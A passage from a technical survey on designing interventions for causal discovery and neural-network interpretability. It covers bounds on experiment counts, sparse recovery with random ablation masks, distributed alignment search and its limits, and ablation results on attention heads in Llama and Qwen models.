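The theorems on latent variables typically require about one intervention per variable. When the variables are already known and measurable, far fewer experiments can be enough if each one changes many variables at once. How many fewer depends on whether the experimenter wants to find a whole causal graph or only which parts of a system affect one output.

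### Mapping a whole causal graph

Randomizing a variable means assigning its values by chance, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. The obvious way to test whether X directly causes Y is to randomize X, hold all the other variables constant, and repeat the experiment for every combination of their values. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2004), in *N−1 Experiments Suffice to Determine the Causal Relations Among N Variables*, calculate that for ten genes with three levels of activity each, this method would require at least 295,245 experiments in the worst case.

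For N variables, where N is greater than two, N − 1 experiments are provably enough, even if each experiment randomizes only one variable. Randomizing a variable shows which others respond to it. The correlations among the other variables show which pairs have a direct link, because directly linked variables stay associated whatever else the analyst controls for. When each experiment randomizes one variable, N − 1 is also the minimum in the worst case. If two linked variables both cause all the rest, randomizing each of the rest takes N − 2 experiments and still doesn't show which of the two causes the other. Choosing each experiment based on earlier results does not lower this minimum.

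Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2005), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, let each experiment randomize any number of variables independently. What the experiment reveals about a pair depends on how many of the two it randomizes:

- If it randomizes exactly one, it shows whether that one causes the other.
- If it randomizes neither, it shows whether they have a direct link, but not always its direction.
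- If it randomizes both, it shows nothing about the link between them.

Binary codes cover every pair efficiently. With N = 8, each variable gets its own binary number from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomizes every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits.

| Experiment | Randomized | Left alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
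| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | None | All |

Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomizes exactly one of the pair. Variables 2 (010) and 3 (011), for example, differ only in the last digit, so experiment 3 shows whether variable 3 causes variable 2. If it doesn't, either 2 causes 3 or they have no link. Experiment 1 can distinguish these cases because it randomizes neither variable. Variable 7 is the only variable that the first three experiments all randomize, so none of them can reveal an arrow into it. The fourth experiment, which is passive observation, can. Four experiments therefore replace seven. In general, log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough when N is a power of two, and some graphs require that many.

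Those difficult graphs depend on an opponent who picks the graph after seeing the list of experiments. Hu, Li and Vetta, in *Randomized Experimental Design for Causal Graph Discovery*, show that choosing the experiments at random defeats this opponent. Suppose every pair of variables is linked, so that the graph puts all the variables in a causal order, and a coin toss decides whether to randomize each variable. The order then splits into runs of neighbours that received the same treatment. If A and B received different treatments, the experiment shows the direction of the arrow between them. If they received the same treatment but belong to different runs, some variable W between them received the other treatment. The experiment then shows that A causes W and W causes B, so the arrow must point from A to B, because the reverse would create a cycle.

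Only pairs within a run remain unresolved. With 1,024 variables, the longest run typically has about ten members, and four experiments with binary codes can resolve all the runs at once. The expected number of experiments grows only as log log N, and no design can beat that rate for every graph.

Random graphs require even fewer experiments. In simulations with up to 15,000 variables, Hu and colleagues never needed more than five experiments, and usually needed one or two. This is mainly because correlations from passive observation already reveal the directions of the arrows wherever two unlinked causes share an effect.

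Sometimes an experimenter can change only a few variables at a time. The formula of Eberhardt and colleagues for at most K variables per experiment is (N/K − 1) + (N/2K) log₂K. For 1,024 variables, the worst-case totals, including passive observation where the design uses it, are:

| Design | Experiments |
|---|---|
| One variable at a time | 1,023 |
| At most 32 at a time | 111 |
| Binary codes, 512 at a time | 11 |
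| Random half, then binary codes | About 6 on average |

Shanmugam, Kocaoglu and colleagues prove in *Learning Causal Graphs with Small Interventions* (2015) that when every pair of variables is linked, even a randomized design needs at least N/2K experiments (16 in the second row) and must manipulate at least N/2 variables in total. Joint designs therefore save experiments by changing more variables in each one.

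All these counts assume no hidden common causes, no feedback, effects that never cancel exactly, and perfect data. Each experiment is assumed to give a complete probability distribution, which in practice takes many runs to estimate, so Eberhardt and colleagues call their bounds combinatorial rather than statistical. They conjecture that 2 log₂(N) experiments suffice for N variables when there are hidden common causes, or 20 experiments for 1,024 variables.

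A neural network has no feedback within a single pass from input to output, but it fits the other assumptions less well. If the activation Y is a fixed function of X, controlling for X makes Y constant, so Y shows no remaining association with a later variable Z even if Y causes Z. The order of the layers gives the direction of every possible arrow in advance, so much of what these designs work out is already known for a network. The open questions are which effects exist and how large they are.

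Steering adds the difficulty that one vector can move several concepts. Choo, Shiragur and Uhler (2024), in *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions*, study a similar problem in gene editing, where an attempt to switch off one gene may hit others. In their model, each action hits a random set of variables. The experimenter knows how likely each action is to separate any linked pair, and sees afterwards which variables it hit. With N variables, checking a proposed graph takes at most on the order of log N times as many actions as the best strategy. Discovering an unknown graph can take on the order of N times as many actions as confirming it would if the graph were already known. Their search algorithm takes at most on the order of (log N)⁴ times as many actions as the best strategy needs for the hardest graph that fits the observational data. With base-2 logarithms and 1,024 variables,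 that factor is 10,000, so the guarantee is of little use. It also wouldn't apply to steering, because nobody sees which concepts a vector moved.

### Finding the few parts that matter

Mapping the whole graph is often unnecessary. In *Meek Separators and Their Applications in Targeted Causal Discovery*, Shiragur, Zhang and Uhler (2023) give the example of a biologist who only needs the arrows among genes related to melanoma. Their algorithm intervenes on one variable at a time, and its expected number of interventions is within a factor of order (log N)² of the minimum needed to find the chosen arrows. That minimum may be far below the minimum for the full graph.

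The corresponding question for a network is which of its N components affect a given output. Let xⱼ be the change in the output after ablating component j. An experimenter ablates a random set of components, measures the total change, and repeats this m times. If the effects add up, the results are

y = Φx + noise,

where row i of the matrix Φ has a 1 for each component ablated in measurement i and a 0 for each of the others. There are N unknowns, so solving for them would normally take N measurements. It takes far fewer if only k of the effects differ from zero. When k = 1 and N = 1,024, ten ablations based on binary codes are enough, because the ones that change the output spell out the component's number. When k is larger the effects overlap, and the analyst looks for the x that fits the measurements with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is the same penalty that makes a sparse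 autoencoder sparse.

According to *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation*, on the order of k log(N/k) measurements recover every such x exactly if the entries of Φ are normally distributed random numbers and there is no noise. For N = 1,024 and k = 5, this gives

5 × ln(1,024/5) = 5 × 5.32 ≈ 27,

compared with 1,024 single ablations. But "on the order of" leaves out a constant. Candès and Recht (2011), in *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models*, cite a bound of 2k ln(N/k) + 5k/4, which comes to 60. Their own theorem uses 2βk ln N + k measurements, where a larger β buys a higher probability of success. With β = 2 that is 144 measurements and a guaranteed success rate of about 89%. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, so fewer may work in practice.

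More experiments are needed when measurements are noisy or when each mask ablates only a few components. If effects are additive, masks that ablate 5% of the components produce about a fifth as much variance in the measurements as masks that ablate half. Each measurement may also need many runs. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested each of 200 random masks on 100 problems, for a total of 20,000 runs.

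The method depends mainly on the assumptions of sparsity and additivity. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states both and treats interactions between attention heads as noise.

Concentrating on components that look promising after the first few measurements does not, in general, work much better than measuring at random. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport, 2011) shows this for measurements that are noisy and limited in strength. After m random measurements, the average squared error is at most on the order of (k/m) log N times the noise variance. No adaptive strategy can get below the order of k/m times the noise variance in the worst case, so adapting reduces the error by at most a logarithmic factor.

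An experimenter who knew the right five components from the start could reduce the error by a further factor of about 200. But effects can be just weak enough that finding them uses up all the measurements. If the effects are large, the experimenter can find them early, and adapting the later measurements can help a great deal.

Adapting can also reduce the number of measurements when x is only approximately sparse. *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (Price and Woodruff, 2012) compares about k log log(N/k) adaptive measurements with k log(N/k) fixed ones. In the example, that is 15 against 38, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring constant factors. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Sparse Recovery* (2011) describes a procedure that achieves the lower rate.

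### Backups and cancelling effects

Perturbing components together can find causes that single ablations miss. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers an OR gate, in which an output C appears if component A or B is working. Ablating A alone changes nothing because B still works, and vice versa. Ablating both removes the output. An experimenter who ablated 1,024 components one at a time would conclude that neither A nor B matters. Testing every pair would take 523,776 experiments. Real transformers can have this structure because some attention heads act as backups for others.

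Random masks sometimes ablate A and B together, but rarely if each mask ablates few components. If each component has a 50% chance of being ablated, a quarter of the masks ablate both. At 5%, it is one mask in 400, and there is about a 61% chance that no mask in a set of 200 ablates both. However, ablating half of a network may destroy every behaviour, and then the measurements can't show what any component does. An additive model also misjudges the pair. If the output falls by 1 only when both are ablated, and p is the chance of ablating each component, the model gives A and B an effect of −p each, so the estimate depends on how much of the rest of the network the masks remove.

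Single interventions can find both components if they restore instead of ablate. In a run on a corrupted input, neither component works, and restoring either one from an intact run brings the output back. With an AND gate, where C needs both A and B, single ablations find both components and single restorations find neither. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that evidence from patching and ablation can disagree for any number of redundant carriers. In its construction, patching any one carrier flips the decision, but ablating one shifts the decision score by only half the unit needed to flip it.

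Restoring backups resembles group testing, which began in the 1940s as a way to screen soldiers for syphilis. A laboratory can mix many blood samples and test the mixture, which is positive if at least one of the soldiers is infected (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, *Group Testing*, 2019). Likewise, restoring a group of components brings the output back if at least one of them is sufficient. Five components out of 1,024 can be chosen in about 9 trillion ways, and a yes-or-no test provides at most one bit of information, so always finding the right five takes at least 44 tests. Choosing each test based on earlier results can reduce the number of tests considerably. *Group Testing on General Set-Systems* (2022) gives an upper bound for such adaptive designs of k log₂(N/k) tests, plus a multiple of k. A fixed design that must never fail needs on the order of k² log N / log k tests. For this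 example, the formulas give about 38 and 108, leaving out the added multiple of k in the first and the constant factor in the second.

The effects of components can cancel each other, unlike infections in pooled blood, where a negative test clears every soldier in the pool. If ablating one component raises the output by 4 and ablating another lowers it by 4, ablating both changes nothing, and an experimenter who relied on that test would dismiss two strong causes. Using many different masks solves this problem as long as the effects add, because some masks include only one of the two components.

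It does not solve the problem when one component responds to another. Suppose the output is A − B, where A = 4 and B is always half of A. The output is normally 2, and ablation changes it as follows:

| Ablated | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2 |
| B | 4 | +2 |
| Both | 0 | −2 |

An additive model based on the single ablations predicts that ablating both will change nothing. Random masks that ablate each component half the time give A an average effect of −3, which differs from both its total effect of −2 and its direct effect of −4 when B is absent. If B always equalled A, ablating A would have no effect, which is the kind of exact cancellation that the causal-graph theorems exclude.

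Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, find components that behave like B in four language models that judge whether statements are true. In each model, one or two neurons account for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 downstream directions reachable from these neurons, 52 oppose them and 16 reinforce them. Ablating the main neurons also removes part of the opposition, so the measured effect understates their importance. In the models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both moved some of the downstream directions by more than the sum of the separate effects. The combined effect of several interventions can therefore be larger or smaller than that sum, and an additive model that fits lightly damaged networks well may not predict the behavior of heavily damaged ones.

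### Random directions in activation space

So far the candidates have been a list of components. A direction can point anywhere in the d-dimensional activation space, so a random one is almost certain to align poorly with any particular target. If we rotate the coordinates so that the target is the first axis, the squared cosine between the target and a random unit vector r is r₁². The squares of r's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d.

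For d = 4,096, that average is about 0.00024 and a typical cosine is 1/64. If the output depends on one direction only, a small push along a random direction therefore has about 1/64 of the effect of an equal push along the right one. There are two ways to compensate, and both are expensive:

- A stronger push needs 64 times the dose. If 10% of the activation's typical length is enough along the right direction, the random push must be 6.4 times that length, which would probably put the network in a state that no input produces.
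- Averaging over more runs needs 64² = 4,096 times as many, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs.

Trying many random directions and keeping the best one hardly helps. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the best of 1,000 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.05 with the target direction, and the chance that any one of them reaches 0.5 is below 10⁻²⁰⁰. If the output depends equally on five perpendicular directions, a random vector has on average 5/4,096, or 0.12%, of its squared length in the space they span.

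Random directions are more useful when an analyst combines their results instead of searching for one that happens to work. Without noise, 4,096 small pushes in independent directions determine the first-order effect of every direction. The sparse-recovery bound would reduce that number only if the effect is sparse in a basis the analyst already knows. An effect along a single direction may still involve every neuron, in which case it is not sparse in the neuron basis. If the network's weights are available, it takes less computation to run one backward pass, which computes the gradient and so gives the first-order effects of all directions on one output. Measuring the effects of larger changes still requires perturbing the network, because the gradient does not capture them.

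Low rank is a more promising kind of simplicity because it does not depend on the choice of basis. Let J be the matrix that describes how small changes in one layer's activation alter a later layer's. If both layers have 4,096 dimensions, J has about 16.8 million entries, but if its rank is r, only r independent input directions affect the later layer. Candès and Recht prove that slightly more than r(6n − 5r) random measurements recover an n × n matrix of rank r with high probability, which is about 123,000 measurements for r = 5. Each of their measurements is a random weighted sum of all the entries, whereas all 4,096 values in the later layer can be recorded in one run of the network. With exact rank 5 and no noise, five random pushes are therefore enough to find every pattern of response in the later layer, and five backward passes from random directions in that layer are enough to find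 the input directions that cause those responses.

### The cost of finding the direction

Finding a good direction also takes runs. Suppose a researcher uses 1,000 labelled prompts to train a probe and 100 more runs to stear along its direction, or 1,100 runs in total. Measuring the same effect as precisely with one typical random direction at the same dose would take about 410,000 runs. The probe method would still take fewer runs even if the researcher had to train and test a hundred probes before finding one whose direction affects the output. But prior knowledge saves runs only if it is right. In the restaurant-review network, the direction u predicted the output perfectly but had no effect on it, so the runs spent finding u would have been wasted.

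With 1,024 components and 100 prompts per measurement, testing each component separately takes 102,400 runs, while testing 144 random masks takes 14,400. Random masks are therefore a good choice when the researcher doesn't know which components matter, only a few of them do, and their effects roughly add. Someone who already suspects the right five could test them individually in 500 runs, but would miss any backups among the other components.

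The compute spent per experiment also depends on how often researchers reuse the directions they find. Training a sparse autoencoder to answer one question may take far more compute than perturbing components at random, but the same dictionary can supply candidate directions for many later experiments. A set of random masks is less reusable. Researchers can record several outputs in the same runs and analyse each separately, but they need new runs to answer a question about different prompts.

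## Testing a proposed causal model against a network

Ablating components and pushing along directions shows how strongly they affect an output, but not what the network computes. A researcher can guess at the computation by proposing a short algorithm that would solve the task, then test whether interventions on the network have the same consequences as matching interventions on the algorithm. If they always do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

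### What counts as a match

Psychologists use the following task to study reasoning about relations. The input consists of four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is yes if the two pairs agree, meaning that both contain equal objects or neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) get a yes, and (A, B, C, C) gets a no. One algorithm judges each pair separately and then compares the judgements:

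V₁ = (w = x), V₂ = (y = z), answer = (V₁ = V₂).

A rival algorithm stores only the first object, w, and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. Both algorithms are always right, so telling which one a network uses requires interchange interventions, not just its answers to ordinary inputs. For example, if the base input is (A, A, B, B) and the source input, which supplies the new value, is (C, C, D, E), copying V₁ from the source leaves the answer as yes, because V₁ is true for both inputs. Copying w instead turns the base input into (C, A, B, B), which changes the answer to no.

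Comparing an algorithm with a network requires two maps, which Saulus and colleagues call the state map and the intervention map. The state map τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The intervention map ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. For every input and every intervention i under study, the two must satisfy

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

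Intervening and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening.

In the most common version, a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own set of neurons, and some neurons may be assigned to no variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that many activation values may translate into the same value of a variable. The algorithm is simpler than the network because it does not distinguish between those activation values.

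Here is a small network for the equality task, with two hidden neurons. It answers yes when |h₁| is greater than |h₂|.

| Input | Activation | V₁ | V₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs equal | (2, 0) | True | True | Yes |
| Only w = x | (0, 2) | True | False | No |
| Only y = z | (0, −2) | False | True | No |
| Neither pair equal | (−2, 0) | False | False | Yes |

Suppose the base input has two equal pairs and the source input has only y = z. Copying V₁ from the source makes it false and changes the algorithm's output to no. In the network, copying the first neuron gives (0, 0) and copying the second gives (2, −2). Both are ties that no input produces, so neither neuron corresponds to V₁. However, V₁ is true exactly when h₁ + h₂ is positive. An interchange along the direction (1, 1)/√2 turns (2, 0) into (0, −2), and the network also outputs no. The direction (1, −1)/√2 works equally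 well for V₂. The algorithm is therefore an abstraction of this network only after a rotation of 45 degrees.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody can guess the right rotation for a layer with hundreds of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, find it by training. Their method, distributed alignment search, works as follows:

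1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number k of dimensions to reserve for each variable.
2. Draw a base input and a source input. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with one variable set to its value for the source input, and record the answer.
3. Run the network on both inputs. Rotate the two activations, copy the k coordinates reserved for the variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and finish the run.
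4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring them closer. The network's weights never change.
5. After training, repeat steps 2 and 3 for many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of pairs for which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

If the rows of the matrix R are the k learned directions, step 3 replaces the base activation h(b) with

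h(b) + RᵀR(h(s) − h(b)),

where h(s) is the source activation. With k = 1 this is an interchange along a single direction. An experimenter can also change several variables at once by copying different subspaces from different sources.

Geiger and colleagues first trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer on the equality task. For the algorithm with V₁ and V₂, the learned rotation reached 100% accuracy in the first layer, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons and about 50% for chance. The algorithm that stores the first object never got above 55% in any layer, so the test clearly favoured one of two algorithms that give identical answers. A further search for the first object's identity within the subspace for V₁ scored 51%, so the network seems to represent the equality itself. In the second and third layers, accuracy for V₁ and V₂ fell to 57% and 50%, perhaps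 because the network had already combined the two judgements.

Their other task used BERT and pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The model decides whether the first sentence implies the second. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the first word implies the second and another for whether the sentences contain a negation, which reverses the answer. Accuracy reached 100% in layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable. But Geiger and colleagues found that they could split the subspace for word implication almost perfectly (98%) into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace stored the two words rather than a separate representation of their relation. A perfect score therefore does not guarantee that a variable's name describes what its subspace stores.

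The scores for both tasks were measured on the pairs used for training, and each is the best of three runs. The search can also partly succeed on a network that has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which answered the equality task at chance. The search could not raise the intervention accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layers were orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input.

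### Results on benchmarks

A harder test is to change one fact without disturbing related ones. RAVEL, a benchmark about cities, has prompts such as "Paris is on the continent of", and its algorithm has separate variables for a city's country, continent and language. The experimenter replaces one of these attributes. The answer should change in the half of the tests where the prompt is about that attribute, and stay the same in the half where it is about a different one.

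Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included part of RAVEL as a task in *MIB*, their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Other tasks include multiple-choice questions, where the variable is the position of the correct choice, and two-digit addition, where it is the carried 1. They compared distributed alignment search with methods that learn which items to select from a ready-made list of neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or sparse autoencoder directions. Each figure in the table is the percentage accuracy for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer, and the last row shows whole-state patching.

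| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Position of answer | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 83 | 64 | 70 | 91 | 65 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 | 73 | 58 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 | 74 | 56 |
| Selected autoencoder directions | 72 | 57 | 57 | 65 | 55 |
| Whole activation | 62 | 53 | 57 | 68 | 45 |

Distributed alignment search did best on every variable, and sparse autoencoder directions did no better than plain neurons. The comparison somewhat favours distributed alignment search, because it is the only method that uses the algorithm to construct its directions. Even so, it failed more than a third of the tests on countries.

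Patching the whole activation is an important baseline for learned subspaces. On RAVEL it scores little more than half, because it changes every attribute at once. But for the answer variable in the multiple-choice task, it reached 100% at the best layer, so a perfect score for a learned subspace in that layer would not be evidence that the subspace is special.

The results for addition were at chance in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in Llama. They suggest that these models may have no variable for the carried one, or may represent it nonlinearly.

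In a later competition on the same benchmark, two entries added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One raised the best scores for Llama on RAVEL from 83, 64 and 70% to 89, 79 and 79%, but left the score for the carried 1 at 65%. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible might learn to compute the variable instead of finding it in the network, and they ask for more controls.

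### Why a flexible map can match anything

A theorem shows how serious that problem is. Suppose that the experimenter replaces the rotation with any invertible function φ. The procedure is otherwise the same: apply φ to both activations, copy the coordinates for one variable, and apply the inverse of φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for any algorithm and any network, some φ gives a perfect match under five assumptions:

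- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that makes the network give it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to assign each variable a neuron, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random real-valued weights almost surely meets the second. The third can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies but seems to hold in practice.

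The proof constructs φ as a kind of lookup table. For a single variable V, it goes roughly like this:

1. A countable set of inputs produces only countably many activations, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. So φ can give each of these activations a code in which every coordinate, taken alone, identifies the activation and therefore the input.
2. One coordinate stands for V. Because it identifies the input, a table can translate it into V's value.
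3. An interchange copies this coordinate from the source and keeps the others from the base. The result is a mixed code that belongs to no real activation, so φ can still pair it with any unused activation.
4. The mixed code identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would answer after the intervention. So φ pairs the code with an activation that makes the network give that answer. There are enough such activations to use a different one for each code, which keeps φ invertible.

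The network's output then matches the algorithm's after every interchange, but only because φ already contains the algorithm. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues used invertible neural networks as φ, trained the same way as the rotations. On the equality task, rotations lost accuracy in the third layer, while the nonlinear maps were nearly perfect in all three. The nonlinear maps also exceeded 80% accuracy on a network with random weights. For the algorithm that stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps were too small. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

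In the other experiment, language models completed sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet a sufficiently complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, so 100% accuracy with such a map doesn't even show that the model can do the task. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, and the results on random networks show that perfect matches are possible in more cases than it guarantees.

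### Replies to the theorem

The map in the proof memorises every activation, so a learned map might not work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their learned maps worked on unseen test sentences, but accuracy was low when the sentences used names that never occurred in training. A test on held-out data is therefore useful mainly if the data differs from the training data in some respect that the algorithm should handle.

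Researchers could also weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Those who study probes debated the same trade-off, because a complex probe can learn a concept itself instead of reading it from the network, but they never agreed on how to weigh the two. Some proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, and the CausalGym benchmark has since applied this control to interventions.

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. The Pythia experiment gives this some support: linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training. But the restriction assumes that networks store the relevant variables in linear subspaces, so a linear search can't test whether they do. It will also miss any variable that is represented nonlinearly, so a low score does not show that the variable is absent.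 Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction only where there is independent reason to expect linear representations.

It is unclear how often the assumption fails. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use nonlinear representations, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported that no causal variable with a nonlinear representation was known in a pretrained large language model. The days of the week form a circle, but a circle lies in a two-dimensional linear subspace and distributed alignment search can copy both dimensions, so this is not a counterexample.

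Even linear maps can produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider the absurd rule that a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject a plural one. No competent model of English follows it. Suppose, though, that an activation has a coordinate a, which is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman" and does not affect the verb. Another coordinate, b, makes the verb plural when it is positive. All the subjects are singular, so b = −1 in every sentence. Now define new coordinates

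z₁ = a and z₂ = b − 2a.

For "man", z₂ = −1 + 2 = 1. Copying z₁ from a sentence about a woman changes a to 1 and leaves z₂ at 1, so b becomes 1 + 2 = 3 and the verb becomes plural. Gender then appears to control the verb, but only because of the coordinates the experimenter chose.

In this example, an interchange along a single direction could raise b by at most 1, which would bring it only to zero. A rotation therefore could not produce the false match here, but it could if the values of a for the two genders were further apart. The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always link two such directions if the inputs form sufficiently compact and well-separated groups. It proves a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions.

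Sutter, Yao and colleagues then returned to the carried one in Llama-3.1-8B, using a rotation followed by an arbitrary invertible linear map on just two coordinates. Interventions could now change the tens digit as the algorithm predicts, but this does not necessarily mean that the earlier methods had missed the variable. Within the two-dimensional plane, sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while moving along the perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by 10, the same arrangement as in the gender example. Ablating the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random planes left it at about 99.1%. The model therefore apparently does not need the plane to add, although backup components could have hidden a larger effect. The same method could also link the carry to changes other than 10, which have no role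 in addition.

For comparison, they applied the method to ordinary subject-verb agreement. The direction that distinguished singular from plural subjects was not perpendicular to the direction that changed the verb, which is what one would expect if the model uses a single variable for both. Besides measuring a learned subspace's interchange intervention accuracy, it therefore helps to examine where ordinary inputs lie in the subspace and whether the model still works without it.

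### Discovering an algorithm

All these tests need an algorithm to start from. Saulus and colleagues try to learn one from the pattern of causal links among low-level variables. They assume that many of these variables have similar causes and effects because a small number of hidden factors connect them. Suppose that neurons 1 to 4 affect neurons 5 to 7 in a later layer as follows:

| Neuron | Affects |
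|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 5, 6 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 6, 7 |

Two factors are enough to explain this pattern. Z₁ depends on neurons 1, 2 and 3 and affects 5 and 6, while Z₂ depends on neurons 3 and 4 and affects 6 and 7. In matrix form,

A = Q ⋄ Rᵀ,

where A records which neurons affect which, Q records which neurons feed each factor, and R records which neurons each factor affects. The symbol ⋄ stands for matrix multiplication with "or" in place of addition. The graph has low rank if the number of factors is smaller than the number of neurons.

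Different sets of factors can sometimes explain the same links. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues assume that each factor has at least one low-level variable that affects only that factor, and at least one that is affected only by that factor. They call this the anchor assumption. In the example, neurons 1 and 5 are anchors for Z₁. The analyst can find everything that Z₁ affects from the links out of neuron 1, and everything that Z₁ depends on from the links into neuron 5. Neurons 4 and 7 do the same for Z₂. The analyst does not need to know in advance which variables are anchors.

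Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors form a causal abstraction of the low-level system. The proof covers every probability distribution over the outside conditions, so the match does not depend on the choice of inputs. Under the anchor assumption and some further conditions, the data also determine the high-level model, up to simple changes in how one expresses it. The researchers tested the theory in simulations with a known abstraction. They also learned abstractions from a neural network that solves an arithmetic task, but their analysis of it was qualitative, so it is weaker evidence than the simulations.

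The idea is also difficult to apply to neural networks because nearly every weight in a fully connected layer is nonzero. Each neuron therefore affects nearly every neuron in the next layer, at least slightly. A single factor would explain that pattern but would be uninformative. The method can find informative factors only if it treats weak links as absent.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) starts from the model's behaviour instead. In its main example, a language model reads a short biography and judges whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually says yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants and other middle-income occupations its answer depends on gender. The probability of a yes sorts the biographies into four classes: high-income, low-income, middle-income men and middle-income women. A concept is a causal differentiating concept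 for two classes if changing it can turn the behaviour of one class into that of the other, and changing any other single concept cannot. Gender is such a concept for the two middle-income classes, and occupation is one for the high- and low-income classes.

The method adds a narrow layer to the language model's final activations and trains it with two goals. The first is for the layer's output z to predict the class c, with a probability proportional to exp(w_c·z), where w_c is a list of weights for that class. The second is to find, for each pair of classes, examples whose values of z differ in only one coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that the first goal alone recovers the concepts up to an invertible linear mixture and a shift, if the true concepts determine behaviour through the same formula. Adding the second goal recovers them up to permutation and scaling, if every concept is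 the differentiating concept for some pair of classes.

On synthetic data with two or three concepts, the average correlation between learned and true concepts was 0.89–0.99, compared with 0.60–0.86 for similar networks trained without the constraint on pairs of classes. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about pairs of classes cannot be verified for real behaviour, such as a model's refusal to answer.

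Despite its name, the method is trained without intervening on the network. Its training data are activations and the behaviour that accompanied them, and the changes in the definition of a differentiating concept are changes to a hypothetical high-level model. Like a probe, the method could therefore find a direction that predicts the output without affecting it. An experimenter still has to intervene on the activations to find out whether the network uses the proposed concepts.

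## Measured efficiency of random and targeted perturbation

Before testing what a component or direction does, a researcher has to find one worth testing among thousands. Several groups have counted how many measurements this search takes. Some perturbed random sets of components, and others used a gradient or an earlier estimate to decide what to perturb next.

### Random sets of attention heads

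Bair and colleagues looked for the attention heads that a language model needs for a particular skill. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw m random masks, each marking a small share of the heads, usually 1–5%. In the better of two designs, every head appears in about the same number of masks.
2. For each mask, set the outputs of the marked heads to zero and measure the model's performance on a sample of the task, such as 100 maths problems.
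3. Fit the earlier additive model y = Φx + noise, with an added baseline score β₀, by minimising (1/2m)‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁.
4. Ablate the five heads with the most negative effects together, and measure performance on the full benchmark.

They applied this to three Llama and three Qwen models with 512 to 1,920 heads each. The tasks were school maths, writing code, swearing and rhyming. For comparison, they ran a greedy search, which ablates every head in turn, keeps the most damaging one switched off, and repeats this until five are off. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so the search takes 5,120 evaluations. A faster version ablates each head once and picks the five most damaging. The table shows how many percentage points Llama's performance fell after they removed the five heads each method chose.

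| Method | Evaluations | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 55 | 20 | 88 | 59 |
| Each head once | 1,024 | 48 | 17 | 60 | 43 |
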